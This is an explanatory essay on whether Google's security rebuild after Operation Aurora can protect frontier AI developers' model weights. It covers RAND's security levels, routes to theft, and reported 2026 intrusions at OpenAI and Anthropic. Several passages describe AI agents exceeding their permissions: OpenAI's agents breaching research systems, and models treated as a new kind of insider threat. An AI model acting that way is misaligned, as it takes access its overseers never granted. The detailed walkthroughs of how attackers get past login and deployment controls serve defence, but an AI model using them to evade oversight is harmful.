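# Whether Google's security model after Operation Aurora can protect the model weights of other AI developers

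## Google's rebuild after 2010 and the ways weights can be stolen

Operation Aurora was a hacking campaign against Google and other large companies in late 2009. Google disclosed it in January 2010 and traced it to China. Over the following decade, Google overhauled how its staff log in, how software reaches its servers, and who can access live systems. It published much of the design so that other firms could follow.

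Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies that develop some of the most capable AI models now have a related problem and less time to solve it than Google had. Their most valuable asset is their model weights, the files of learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has those files can run the model without its developer. Google's rebuild is the obvious precedent because it also began with a theft of files, though source code and weights differ in ways that are important to the victim.

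### What the Aurora attackers took

On 12 January 2010, Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, wrote in *A new approach to China* that Google had detected a targeted attack on its corporate infrastructure in mid-December. He wrote that the attackers had stolen intellectual property, but did not say what. They had also targeted at least twenty other large companies, in industries including finance, technology, media and chemicals. Drummond thought that a primary goal was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and that the attackers had mostly failed, getting into two accounts and seeing account details and subject lines but no message text.

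The New York Times reported that the intruders had taken the source code of Gaia, the program that controls sign-in to almost all of Google's web services. They apparently did not get users' passwords, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Attack on Google In January Supposedly Targeted Critical Password System*. CBS News' *Cyberattack Targeted Google Password System* reported that the raid lasted less than two days and that independent experts worried the thieves might find weaknesses in the code before Google did. Investigators at first suspected two campuses in China, but came to think that the attackers might have hidden their location.

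The attack on Google began when someone sent an employee in China an instant message with a link to a website that infected the employee's computer. From that machine, the attackers moved on to the computers of software developers at Google's headquarters, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers stole Google password program*, which retold the Times story. Across the campaign, they targeted the systems in which companies store and track their source code. *Operation Aurora*, an entry in the software foundation CNCF's catalogue of such compromises, identifies a Perforce product with known security holes as the likely weak point. Such access would have let the attackers quietly alter code as well as copy it. CNCF also counts more than 34 affected organisations, well above Google's first figure.

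The Japan Times' *China tapped Google server secrets* (2013) reported that the hackers had also reached a database with years of information about targets of American surveillance, including court orders, according to current and former US officials. The officials suspected that the hackers wanted to learn which Chinese operatives in the United States were being watched. It remained unclear how much the hackers learned. The public got even this partial account of one company's losses only after more than three years, which is a reason for caution about any AI developer's apparently clean record.

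### How long the rebuild took

Google started rebuilding at once, and Drummond's post already mentioned changes to its infrastructure. One blunt early measure was to let staff have a Windows PC only if they made a business case for it. iTnews' *Google's plan to kill the corporate network* later reported that the company had 43,000 Apple devices, about a thousand more than it had staff.

The deeper changes were slow. The best documented is zero-trust access, which Google calls BeyondCorp in its own version. It grants or refuses each request based on the user's identity and the state of the device, regardless of the network the request comes from. Before this, computers on the office network could reach internal services directly, and staff elsewhere connected to it through a VPN. Google (2019) wrote that it had concluded by 2011 that this arrangement was a problem. Peck, Beske and Saltonstall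 (2017), all Google staff, explained to other organisations how the company had moved off its old network without hurting productivity. Yet Google's *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN*, written several years into the migration, still called the system "a work in progress". In 2020 Google described the migration as an eight-year effort and wrote that most of its employees used the system every day.

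The other main parts of the rebuild fall in the same decade:

- Hardware security keys are physical devices that prove identity with a cryptographic signature valid only for the genuine site. Google made them compulsory for its whole staff in about 2017.
- Production lockdown means rules enforced by software, so that only reviewed code runs on live servers and people cannot act on them directly. Google published a full description of its system in late 2019.
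- Custom security chips check that a server starts up with untampered software. Google announced its own chip, Titan, in 2017.

The dates for the chips and the production controls are publication dates, so the engineering must have started earlier. Even so, every part of the rebuild except the quick fixes seems to have taken more than a year or two.

### What a thief of weights would get

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs are good enough. The weights are the final values of those numbers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), written for the non-profit research organisation RAND, has become the common reference on protecting them. It focuses on the weights because they are the product of everything expensive in developing a model: the computing power, the data and the research.

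Training a model costs far more than running a stolen copy. RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a finished model then cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. To use stolen weights, a thief needs enough computing power to run the model and a description of its architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights.

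RAND put the size of weight files at terabytes, based on an estimate for GPT-4, and expected it to grow. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each fills two terabytes. This size is one of the few facts that help the defender, since a transfer that large is easier to notice and slow down than the theft of a document. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with research ideas, which sit in code, chat messages and people's heads and can leak in a conversation. A developer can't confine what its researchers know to a few guarded servers, as it can with its weights.

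Gathering them is still work, because weights have to be in several places to be useful. RAND distinguishes five environments:

- the cluster that trains the model;
- the research systems where staff fine-tune and study it;
- deployment for the company's own use;
- the servers that answer paying customers;
- in some cases, the premises of another organisation that runs the model itself.

People also make extra copies of weights for convenience. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of a cross-industry task force on defending AI developers against top state attackers, mentioned that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected developers to end the practice. Each extra copy matters because attackers can choose which one to steal, so even a well-guarded server doesn't protect the weights if a weaker machine also holds them.

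The theft of weights also cannot be undone. After Aurora, Google could change its sign-in code and its network, and each change made the stolen version of Gaia less valuable. A developer cannot do the same for stolen weights, because the thief runs the copy on machines that the developer's patches and revocations don't reach. Thiergart points out that the thief can also remove the safety training that the developer added before release. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a stolen weight file can be run and fine-tuned at once, without further research, whereas a stolen idea still requires a team and computing power. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time as having leaked irreversibly by 2024, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. A stolen model does lose value as newer ones overtake it, but the victim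 has no control over that.

### RAND's security levels and the attackers behind them

How well a developer protects its weights depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND therefore defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to a tier of attacker, or "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5. A system is at SL3, for instance, if it can probably stop OC3 attackers. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists, and drew up a benchmark of security measures for each level. Each level includes the measures for all the levels below it.

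| Level | Attacker it should stop | Who that covers | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | Skilled individuals; capable groups making a moderate effort | Hardware security keys, weights kept off local devices, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of defence |
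| SL4 | OC4: standard operations of leading state hackers | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | The handful of operations such a state cares about most | Weights on a fully isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

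(Confidential computing means processing data in a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read.)

The top two tiers, OC4 and OC5, differ mostly in how much priority a state gives the operation. A leading state can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a few at OC5. An OC5 operation may have the equivalent of a thousand specialists, with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

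Hardware keys and approval by a second person, two of Google's best-known measures, appear fairly low in the table, at SL2 and SL3 respectively. Zero trust appears in the benchmarks from SL1 to SL4, in stricter forms at higher levels. A developer could therefore copy much of what Google built and still fall short of the levels meant to stop states. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps some SL4 measures at the most advanced and much weaker security at others. She stressed that no company publicly states its level, so this dated estimate is one well-placed person's impression.

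RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The levels are still in use, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their 2026 framework for research secrets on them.

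RAND also lists 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct methods that could help someone reach and copy weights, in nine categories that run from phishing to military takeover. Most have been used in real cases. The experts scored how feasible each vector was for each tier of attacker, assuming a target with only ordinary SL1 protection. They rated eight as likely infeasible below OC4 but feasible for states, though the report's summary puts the number at about a dozen. Nevo and colleagues warn that weakness to a single vector is usually enough to compromise an organisation's security, and that spending on one category does not make up for a weakness in another.

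### Five routes to the weights

Thirty-eight vectors are too many to check each of Google's controls against, but most of them follow one of five routes, which differ in whom or what the attacker has to subvert.

The first is *a stolen employee login*. The attacker poses as an employee by using that person's password, session or infected computer, which is how Aurora began. Ordinary multifactor login is only a modest obstacle. RAND describes a $400-a-month phishing service that gets past it, and the intruder who broke into Uber in 2022 talked his way past an authentication app.

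An attacker can exploit *a software flaw in production* without involving any employee. The flaw may be in the servers that store or run the model, or in the machine-learning software on them. The valuable flaws are zero-days, which the software's maker does not yet know about. RAND gives market prices for them from $10,000 to $2.5 million, and cites an earlier study in which the median zero-day lasted five years before an outsider found it.

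An *insider* is someone with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor, who misuses it or acts under coercion. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes bribery, extortion and getting a candidate hired for the purpose. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about a lot, but they generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. That risk extends beyond researchers, because some staff in operations or legal departments have emergency access that bypasses the normal defences.

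*Tampered hardware, a supplier or data-centre staff* count as one route because in each case the weak point is people or equipment the developer does not fully control. Thieves broke into the American retailer Target through its heating and air-conditioning contractor. A state can go much further, as the CIA and German intelligence did when they secretly owned Crypto AG, a maker of encryption machines, and weakened the devices it sold.

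The last route is through *the developer's own AI agents*. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, such as writing and running code, and inside an AI company it may have access much like an engineer's. An outsider could trick it into misusing that access, or it could exceed its instructions or permissions with no outsider involved. RAND's 2024 list includes prompts that make a system execute code, but not agents that act by themselves. Thiergart argued a year later that developers should treat their models as a new type of insider threat, which might use methods that nobody has yet defended against. Google designed its controls for people and programs, so its response to the 2010 attack offers less direct guidance on this route than on the others.

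Real attacks combine routes. The Aurora intruders started from one employee's computer and then probably exploited flaws in the software that stored the code. A control that stopped either step might have prevented the theft.

A few of RAND's attack vectors fall outside the five. Armed break-ins and military takeovers are matters for governments. Model extraction and distillation use a model's answers to queries to reconstruct or imitate it, without taking the weight files.

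### Three tests of whether a control transfers

"Transfer" could mean several things, and a control can do well on one meaning and badly on another. Here it means passing three tests.

A control passes the copying test if another developer can buy it, adopt a published design for it or build it in the time available. Anyone can order a hardware key, but putting a custom chip in every server is harder for a company that rents its servers.

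A control passes the route test if it closes, or at least narrows, one of the five routes to the weights. Google built its defences to protect its email, advertising and source code, and some of them may do that well without making the weights any safer. Each route has to be checked separately, because a measure that defeats phishing does not stop theft by an engineer who has permission to read the files.

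The state test is whether the control still works against an OC5 attacker. Part of the difference at that tier is quantity. RAND observes that defending against someone with two zero-days is very different from defending against someone with fifty, who can also get through the monitoring software and several layers of defence. States also have means that no criminal group has. China, for example, requires people who find zero-days to report them to the government before telling the product's maker.

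It is more useful to ask how much a control adds to an attacker's costs than whether it passes the state test, which almost everything would fail given RAND's view that SL5 was out of reach in 2024. Thiergart thinks the industry is about three years late but still expects that developers can make attacks far more expensive. Google's own record does not show whether its rebuilt security works. RAND names the company among organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches, but the breach it cites is Aurora, which came before the rebuild. RAND also reports that most of the top-tier state operations known to the national security experts it interviewed never became public, so a lack of reported thefts since Aurora would be weak evidence that the new system works.

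## Employee logins: hardware keys and access checked at every request

Aurora began with one employee's infected computer. Two parts of Google's rebuild address that kind of attack. Hardware security keys make a stolen password nearly useless by itself, and BeyondCorp, Google's version of zero-trust access, makes a foothold on the office network much less useful to an attacker.

### How a hardware key defeats a fake site

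Google's staff used to log in with a password and a one-time code. A fake login page can defeat this by asking for both and passing them to the real site while the code is still valid. *Security Keys* (Lang, Czeskis and colleagues, 2016), Google's paper on the hardware keys that replaced the codes, assumed that most users would fall for a good imitation of a familiar site and aimed to keep their logins secure even when they did.

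Their device plugs into the computer and relies on a pair of linked cryptographic keys. The private one makes signatures, and the public one can check those signatures but cannot make them. When an employee registers the device with a site, it creates a new pair for that site's web address. The site stores the public key, and only the device can use the private one. A later login goes like this:

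1. The site sends the browser a challenge, which is a fresh random value, and a label for the key pair it wants the device to use.
2. The browser passes the label and a scrambled form of the challenge to the device, together with the address of the site it is really connected to.
3. The device checks that it made this key pair for this address, and refuses if it did not.
4. The employee touches the device to show that a person is there. The device then signs the scrambled challenge and a counter that rises with every signature.
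5. The site checks the signature against the public key it stored. It also checks the counter, since a number lower than the last one suggests that someone has cloned the device.

If an engineer types a password into a convincing copy of the login page, the attacker can send it to the real site, receive a genuine challenge and forward that to the engineer's browser. But the browser gives the device the fake site's address, and even if the engineer notices nothing wrong, the device returns an error because its key pair belongs to the real site's address. Registering the device with the fake site wouldn't help the attacker, because that would create a new pair that the real site has no record of. The attacker can't reuse an old signature either, because each login has its own challenge.

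A more capable attacker might control the network and forge the real site's credentials, so that the browser reports the correct address. If the browser and the site both support it, the signed data also identifies the encrypted connection. The site can then detect that the browser's connection ends somewhere other than the site, and stop the login.

### Google's results with the keys

Google tracked its switch from one-time codes to hardware keys from mid-2014 to late 2015, by which time the vast majority of the company had given up the codes. Lang and colleagues report that more than 50,000 employees had keys. In a two-day sample, 3% of logins with one-time codes failed, while none of those with keys did. Logging in was also quicker, and Google's support staff estimated that the change saved them thousands of hours a year. Lang and colleagues give no comparable figure for security because,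 as they point out, the benefit consists of attacks that did not happen.

Later sources make stronger claims. In a report republished by Security Boulevard (2018), the security journalist Brian Krebs wrote that the keys had neutralised phishing of Google's employees. He also wrote that staff had relied on one-time codes until 2017, which fits the earlier paper if the last of them had to switch that year. Yubico, which makes such keys and advertises Google as a customer, claims "no confirmed account takeovers" since Google deployed them at scale.

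Google and its supplier both benefit from these results, and "confirmed" excludes takeovers that nobody noticed. Google also made many other security changes in the same years, so the keys may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the claim about phishing is easy to believe, because the protection doesn't depend on thousands of people staying alert.

### One request through Google's access proxy

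A hardware key verifies who is logging in, but it doesn't control what happens afterwards. On a traditional company network, an intruder could often do whatever they liked. Ward and Beyer argued in *BeyondCorp* (2014), Google's first paper on its new system, that once an attacker gets past a firewall, the privileged internal network behind it is fairly easy to reach.

When an engineer working from home opens an internal bug tracker, the request goes to Google's access proxy, a server that stands in front of many internal applications and applies the company's rules for all of them. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016), a later paper on how Google put the system into practice, describes the checks involved.

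The laptop identifies itself with a certificate, a cryptographic credential. The certificate alone does not grant access. The system uses it to find the laptop's record in an inventory of the company's devices. That inventory drew on more than 15 data sources and took in about three million changes a day. Software collects some of the information in the record automatically, such as the operating system version, the installed programs and the result of the last security scan. IT staff enter other facts by hand, including who owns the laptop and who may use it.

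A program called the Trust Inferer has already used that record to give the laptop a trust tier. To reach a high tier, a device might need an encrypted disk, the latest security patches, working management software and data that agree across all sources. The program recalculates the tier when something changes or when the device stops sending updates, and the new tier usually reaches the proxy in less than a second.

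Access also depends on who the engineer is and how they logged in. The bug tracker's policy might admit only members of an engineering group who have just logged in with a second factor and are using a device at or above a certain tier. For each request, the proxy checks with a central service, which decides whether to allow access.

The tiers allow a laptop to have partial access. One that lacks a few minor patches may lose access to some applications and keep others. If it lacks a critical patch, or its antivirus software reports an infection, it may reach only the services that can repair it. A laptop reported stolen can lose all access. Users of devices that can reach more sensitive data also have to prove more often that they are present, and the devices' credentials expire sooner. Google (2019) wrote that it had not known how many tiers to create, because more tiers allow finer rules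 but confuse the people who have to apply them.

### Three ways to misuse a login

| Case | Hardware key | Check at every request |
|---|---|---|
| Phished password | Stops it | Stops it again, because the attacker's computer is unknown |
| Session stolen from an infected laptop | Does not stop it | Stops use from another computer, but often not from the same laptop |
| Legitimate user with bad intent | Does not stop it | Limits which systems the person can reach |

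An attacker who has only a phished password is easy to stop. Without the hardware key, the attacker can't get past the login page. Even if they did, their computer would have no certificate and no record in the inventory.

Hardware keys protect the login but don't stop an attacker from stealing the session that follows. After a login, a site usually gives the browser a cookie, a small file that lets the user carry on without logging in again, and malicious software on the laptop can copy it. One of the two attacks that Lang and colleagues distinguish is session duplication, in which the attacker uses the stolen credentials from another computer. BeyondCorp is good at stopping this because the other computer lacks the right certificate. If the attacker copies the certificate as well, the system should detect the same certificate on a machine with different serial numbers and lower its trust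 tier.

In session riding, the attacker works through the infected laptop while its owner is using it, so every request comes from the right person's session on the right machine. The access check helps only if other software has detected the infection or the laptop has missed a patch. A state with a zero-day has a fair chance of infecting a fully patched laptop without being detected. Requiring the employee to touch the key before each sensitive action would slow the attacker down, but the key has no screen to show what the touch approves. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that a clever attacker could change the action being approved.

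Access checks can't prevent theft by an employee whose job requires access to the weights, because that employee legitimately passes all of them. Narrow access groups can keep other employees, such as salespeople, away from a training cluster, and records of users and devices may help investigators after a theft.

AI agents complicate these cases because programs also have credentials but cannot physically touch a key. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into its own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026), the agents combined several weaknesses, including credentials that had leaked online. Issuing a hardware key to every employee would not have protected a leaked credential that works without one. An agent running on an engineer's laptop under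 the engineer's login also looks much like a session rider to the access proxy.

### Buying the controls and enforcing them

Other AI developers can easily copy Google's use of hardware keys. Lang and colleagues found some on sale for $6, and Google gave each employee about two. Even at $60 a key, giving two each to 5,000 people would cost $600,000, which is trivial for a company that spends many millions on training a model. It is harder to refuse every weaker way of logging in, including those staff use when they lose a key.

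Checking access at every request takes more work, though a young company has fewer old systems to migrate. Google had to keep old applications running during its migration, and its simulations of the new rules found services still running that it had supposedly shut down. Phones were easier to migrate than other devices because they had few older ways of connecting. A company whose tools have always run in a web browser should have a similar advantage.

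The system still needs an accurate inventory of devices, which is tedious to maintain. Osborn and colleagues describe typing errors when new machines arrived and records that became muddled when technicians moved parts between computers. Google also had to grant exceptions for services that could not meet the rules. It gave each exception a named owner and an expiry date, but the growing number of special cases made it harder to explain why the system had refused someone access.

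Anthropic appears to have copied much of this. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes ASL-3, the security standard the company adopted with Claude Opus 4. The measures include hardware keys, a single login for many services, session timeouts, checks on devices and "context-aware" access controls, a term Google also uses. Anthropic also lets only approved programs run on staff computers. This is directly relevant to the problem of the infected laptop, although the company claims only that this measure and its monitoring software block "less sophisticated malware".

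The list does not show how strictly Anthropic applies each measure. Anthropic planned to reduce "exceptions and bypasses", so at least some existed. ASL-3 does not cover state attackers who specifically target the company, so Anthropic has not claimed that these controls would stop them.

OpenAI described its plans in more general terms in August 2026. Help Net Security reported that the company said it was investing in network isolation, monitoring and access controls, and using AI models to look for excessive permissions and unintended connections between its systems. Those are sensible measures after the July incident, but outsiders cannot tell from this description whether OpenAI requires a hardware key for every login.

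### Intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic

Outsiders have got into the two companies' internal systems at least three times since 2023. Security researchers carried out two of the three intrusions and reported them.

In early 2023, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and trains its models, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Does Not Disclose AI Technology Chatroom Hacking Incident*, which summarised a New York Times story. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but not the public, who learned of the breach from the Times in July 2024. Fortune (2024) reported no suspected link to a foreign government.

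A Reuters investigation that NDTV carried in November 2026 added that the hacker took details about GPT-4. OpenAI replied that the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. That limits the damage, but it also means almost any employee's account would have been enough to reach them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, had written an internal memo about the risk of Chinese infiltration, titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", and he shared it with some board members after the breach.

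On 25 July 2026, three researchers from the security startup Hacktron AI took over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, according to their own post, quoted in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026). Through those accounts they reached OpenAI's private code. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* reported that they submitted a harmless change as proof and then stopped, and that they say they did not study or download the code. OpenAI reportedly fixed the problem within 14 hours of their report and paid them $6,500.

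OpenAI confirmed the incident to the news agency AFP and thanked the researchers, according to Mediafax's *Război între AI-uri*. The researchers also argued that the employees' accounts could have given access to a very large amount of other data, because users can connect their accounts to Slack and email, but they did not try this. According to NDTV, OpenAI said the shared code repository that Hacktron reached does not contain model weights.

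*Cathedral Systems and Anthropic, October 2026.* Cathedral, another security startup, told Anthropic in early October that it had entered the company's internal systems. It says its AI agents took less than 12 hours to reach meeting transcripts, salary data, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reported that Cathedral's human researchers had first tried for several days without success.

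Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. According to Inc. Russia's fuller summary of the original Washington Post story, Anthropic's monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic also switched off the affected services until their suppliers had fixed them, and said it had found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

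The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of breaking the rules of its reward programme by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) points out that each has an interest in the dispute, since an alarming report is good advertising for a company that sells security. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Post. He thought they were significant and that Anthropic could have handled its outside software much better.

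OpenAI seems to have taken Cathedral seriously. On 3 November it announced that Cathedral's researchers would help test its defences, in a post reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. It also raised its top reward for reporting a flaw to $172,000, including bonuses.

Nobody has reported the theft of weights in any of these cases. Hacktron says it stopped once it had proved its point, and Cathedral says it limited what it accessed. Neither is known to have tried to reach the weights, so we can't infer much about how well the companies guard them. The cases therefore don't establish Infobae's conclusion that stronger defenses around the models stopped the intruders.

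The 2026 cases expose a gap in the login controls. Both intrusions began in software made by other companies, and neither reportedly involved a phished employee, so a hardware key would probably have made little difference to how they started. Google could put the tools it built behind its own proxy, but a young company that buys its chat, sales and personnel software depends partly on how well each supplier protects its logins, and on what else the company has allowed that software to reach.

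What the intruders saw could still help someone steal weights later. Internal messages may show who has access to a model and where the company keeps it. Access to code is more worrying, because an attacker who can alter the software on the right servers doesn't need the login of anyone allowed to read the weights. Hacktron only proposed a change. Whether a malicious change would have been accepted and run depends on who must review new code and what code the servers are set up to run.

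## Keeping people and unreviewed software out of production

Hacktron's researchers submitted a harmless change to OpenAI's code, but a thief would want to run a malicious change on the servers that can read the weights. Google's production lockdown is meant to prevent this by keeping unreviewed code off live servers and blocking people from accessing them directly.

### From a code change to a running program

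BeyondProd, Google's security model for live servers, extends zero-trust access from people to programs. A program's access to data depends on its code, the machine it runs on and its identity, not on its location on the internal network.

The part that checks the code is Binary Authorization for Borg. Borg is the system that assigns programs to Google's servers, and Google has said that it launches more than four billion containers, or packaged programs, a week. Nobody could inspect that many launches by hand, so software does the checking. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes the steps:

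1. **Code review.** An engineer submits a change to the central repository, which holds most of Google's source code. At least one other engineer must approve it, and the owners of the affected system have to agree.
2. **Trusted build.** An isolated build system turns the source code into a program. The engineers who request a build have no access to the environment where it happens.
3. **Signed record of origin.** The build system issues a signed certificate that lists the source code, the other software that went into the program, the build settings and a cryptographic fingerprint of the result. If someone alters the program later, the fingerprint no longer matches.
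4. **Check at deployment.** When someone asks Borg to run the program, Borg compares it with a policy that the service's owners wrote. By default, both the code and the settings must come from the repository, which generally means that someone has reviewed them. Borg rejects a program that fails, even if the person asking has permission to run the service.
5. **Service identity.** A program that passes receives the cryptographic credentials of its service, and uses them whenever it requests data from another service.

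Programs receive their credentials last, so an unapproved program has none to present, and the services that hold sensitive data reject its requests. The machine must also pass a startup check before it can host these credentials. For users' data, Google adds a short-lived ticket that proves which user made the request, so a service's own identity may not be enough to fetch someone's files.

Reviewing the settings matters as much as reviewing the code, because an attacker could otherwise start an approved program with an option that sends its output somewhere else. The policy is also code, so loosening it requires a second person's approval. After a program starts, Google checks at least once a day that it still complies with the policy.

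Google's controls on production software have gaps. Google acknowledges that individual changes outside developers make to the open-source software it uses often don't get the same review as changes to its own code. Staff can also override the deployment check in an emergency. They must give a reason, and the system saves a record of the code and alerts the central security team and the team that owns the service.

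Google (2021) wrote that it had used Binary Authorization for more than eight years and that it was mandatory for all production workloads. The system must therefore have been running by about 2013, three years after Google disclosed Aurora. "Mandatory" slightly overstates the requirement, because every service needs a policy, but a service without sensitive data can have a weak one or turn the check off. In 2024, Google said that "the majority" of its production workloads ran software verifiably built from reviewed code.

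Another developer could copy this design, since Google has published it and turned its main ideas into a public framework called SLSA. The main work is getting every team to use it. This was easier for Google because most of its teams already shared a repository, build system and deployment method, and were used to code review. Google also let each service start in a mode that only logged violations, so its owners could fix problems before the system blocked anything. An AI company whose teams each deploy software differently would have to standardise first.

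### Replacing direct access with tools

Checks on software do not stop people from acting on a server directly. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, used to have broad access to those services. Many staff could also log in to machines through SSH, a standard tool for typing commands on a remote computer. An engineer with that access could read a service's data or steal its credentials without deploying new software.

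*Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a talk by two Google engineers, describes another weakness. Even if every program has passed review, one engineer acting alone could shut down a service or restore an old version with a known security flaw.

Google's rule is that every change to production must come from automation, pass a software check first, or go through an emergency mechanism that leaves a record. When people need to act, they send commands to a "safe proxy", a program between them and the servers. Google gives the example of an engineer who wants to stop a running program. The proxy logs the request and checks that the engineer belongs to the right group. It then waits for someone in a second group to approve, runs the command and returns the result. The servers reject administrative commands that arrive any other way, except in emergencies.

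Proxies can also limit how fast someone reads data. Czapiński and Wolafka suggest this as a way to stop people from copying user data in bulk, and it would be at least as useful for protecting model weights, which are very large files.

Google removed SSH in several stages, according to its account of how it protects production. It first recorded all SSH use centrally, then replaced routine uses with narrow interfaces that each offer a few fixed operations, and sent less predictable commands through proxies. Staff who need more access can request it temporarily, usually for less than a day, and someone else must approve the request. A few teams that work on low-level systems can still open a remote session, also with approval.

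One person can still act alone if Google has locked itself out of its own systems. Google keeps the keys for this emergency access offline on tamper-resistant hardware, and the system records the whole session. Any developer that copies the design will need similar access and will have to guard it closely.

### Google's figures on the effect

Google's main figure is an estimate that the new rules could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages in scope. Its engineers chose criteria for the kinds of outage that the rules might affect, applied them to a sample of past incident reports and extrapolated to the rest. According to Czapiński and Wolafka, the savings were significantly higher than the cost of adopting the system.

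They also show why the number of people with access matters. Suppose a healthy team has 14 engineers and each has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage. The chance of at least one such outage is

1 − 0.999¹⁴ ≈ 1.4%

for one team. With 100 teams, or 1,400 engineers, it is

1 − 0.999¹⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 75%.

The 0.1% is an assumption, and the calculation also assumes that people make mistakes independently. Still, the same reasoning applies to theft. If 1,400 accounts can each read the weights, an attacker needs to compromise only the least secure one, so reducing the number of accounts with access lowers the risk even if nobody becomes more careful.

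None of this measures how many thefts the controls prevented. Google (2019) credits Binary Authorization with reducing insider risk, which is plausible but much harder to measure than outages. The outage figure helps explain how such controls can win support inside a company, because preventing outages justifies their cost even if no spy targets the company.

### An attacker on an engineer's laptop

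Suppose an AI developer has copied Google's whole chain and keeps the weights in storage that only the program serving its customers can read. An attacker has infected the laptop of an engineer on the serving team and is working through the engineer's session, so the login checks all pass. The attacker wants to run a small program they have written to read the weights.

Running the attacker's program on the laptop fails because the storage accepts requests only from the serving program's identity, which the engineer does not hold. The attacker might then try to run it on the cluster as part of the serving system. The engineer is allowed to start programs for that service, but this one has no certificate tracing it to reviewed code, so it never receives the serving program's credentials. The attacker could start it under another identity with a looser policy, but the storage would reject its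 requests.

A flaw in the operating system might let a program with few permissions take over other programs on the same machine. Google therefore runs unreviewed programs on separate machines from programs that handle sensitive data.

The attacker could submit the program for review in the engineer's name. A colleague would probably reject code that plainly copies the weights, but might miss a subtle flaw in a long, useful change. The attacker could also infect the colleague's laptop and approve the change from there, or hide the code in an outside library that the serving program already uses.

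Logging in to the live servers is no easier, because SSH is closed to most staff and the proxy requires a second person's approval before it runs a risky command. The attacker's best hope here is that a hurried colleague will approve a plausible request.

The emergency override is more dangerous because it exists to run code that nobody has reviewed. Using it sets off an alert, but a two-terabyte file can be copied in less than half an hour over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, so an alert read the next morning would come too late to stop the copying. For its most critical services, Google requires a second person's approval even in an emergency, and a developer should require the same for any system that can read the weights.

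The chain protects least against a flaw in the serving program itself. That program has passed every check and has to read the weights to do its job, so an attacker who takes control of it through a zero-day can read them too. BeyondProd would make it harder for the attacker to move on to other services, but the attacker would already have the weights.

These controls therefore make a stolen login much less useful. An attacker who controls one laptop would also need a careless or compromised colleague, a well-hidden flaw or a zero-day. That should stop many criminals. An OC5 attacker could probably still get through, but it would take more effort and give the defender more chances to notice.

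### Why research clusters are harder

This security model is well suited to serving customers because the software changes through planned releases, the same program loads the same files each time, and staff rarely need access to the weights.

In a research cluster, by contrast, where staff train and study models, a researcher may load the weights in an interactive session, examine the model's behavior, change a few lines of code and run it again, many times a day. If a colleague had to approve every version, the work would become very slow, or colleagues would start approving changes without reading them.

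Google has the same difficulty. Its paper on Binary Authorization says that machine-learning code under iterative development is not well suited to human review before deployment. Google uses "alternative controls" for this code but does not describe them, although they are the part of the design that AI developers most need to copy.

Google lets other experiments run unreviewed programs on separate development machines, since the usual checks might slow down early work. This is reasonable when the experiments involve no sensitive data. Research on a frontier model combines unreviewed code with the developer's most valuable files, so neither production nor development machines are suitable. The developer has to put the weights on machines that run unreviewed code, slow the research down with checks, or find another way for researchers to use the model.

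Competition makes it tempting for AI developers to put speed ahead of security. Describing the companies' priorities, Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to NDTV. Companies also tend to make exceptions to controls that researchers find unbearable.

The most promising way out is to let researchers use the weights without holding a copy. Google's narrow interfaces were built for administrators, but the idea carries over. One service could hold the weights and offer researchers a few operations:

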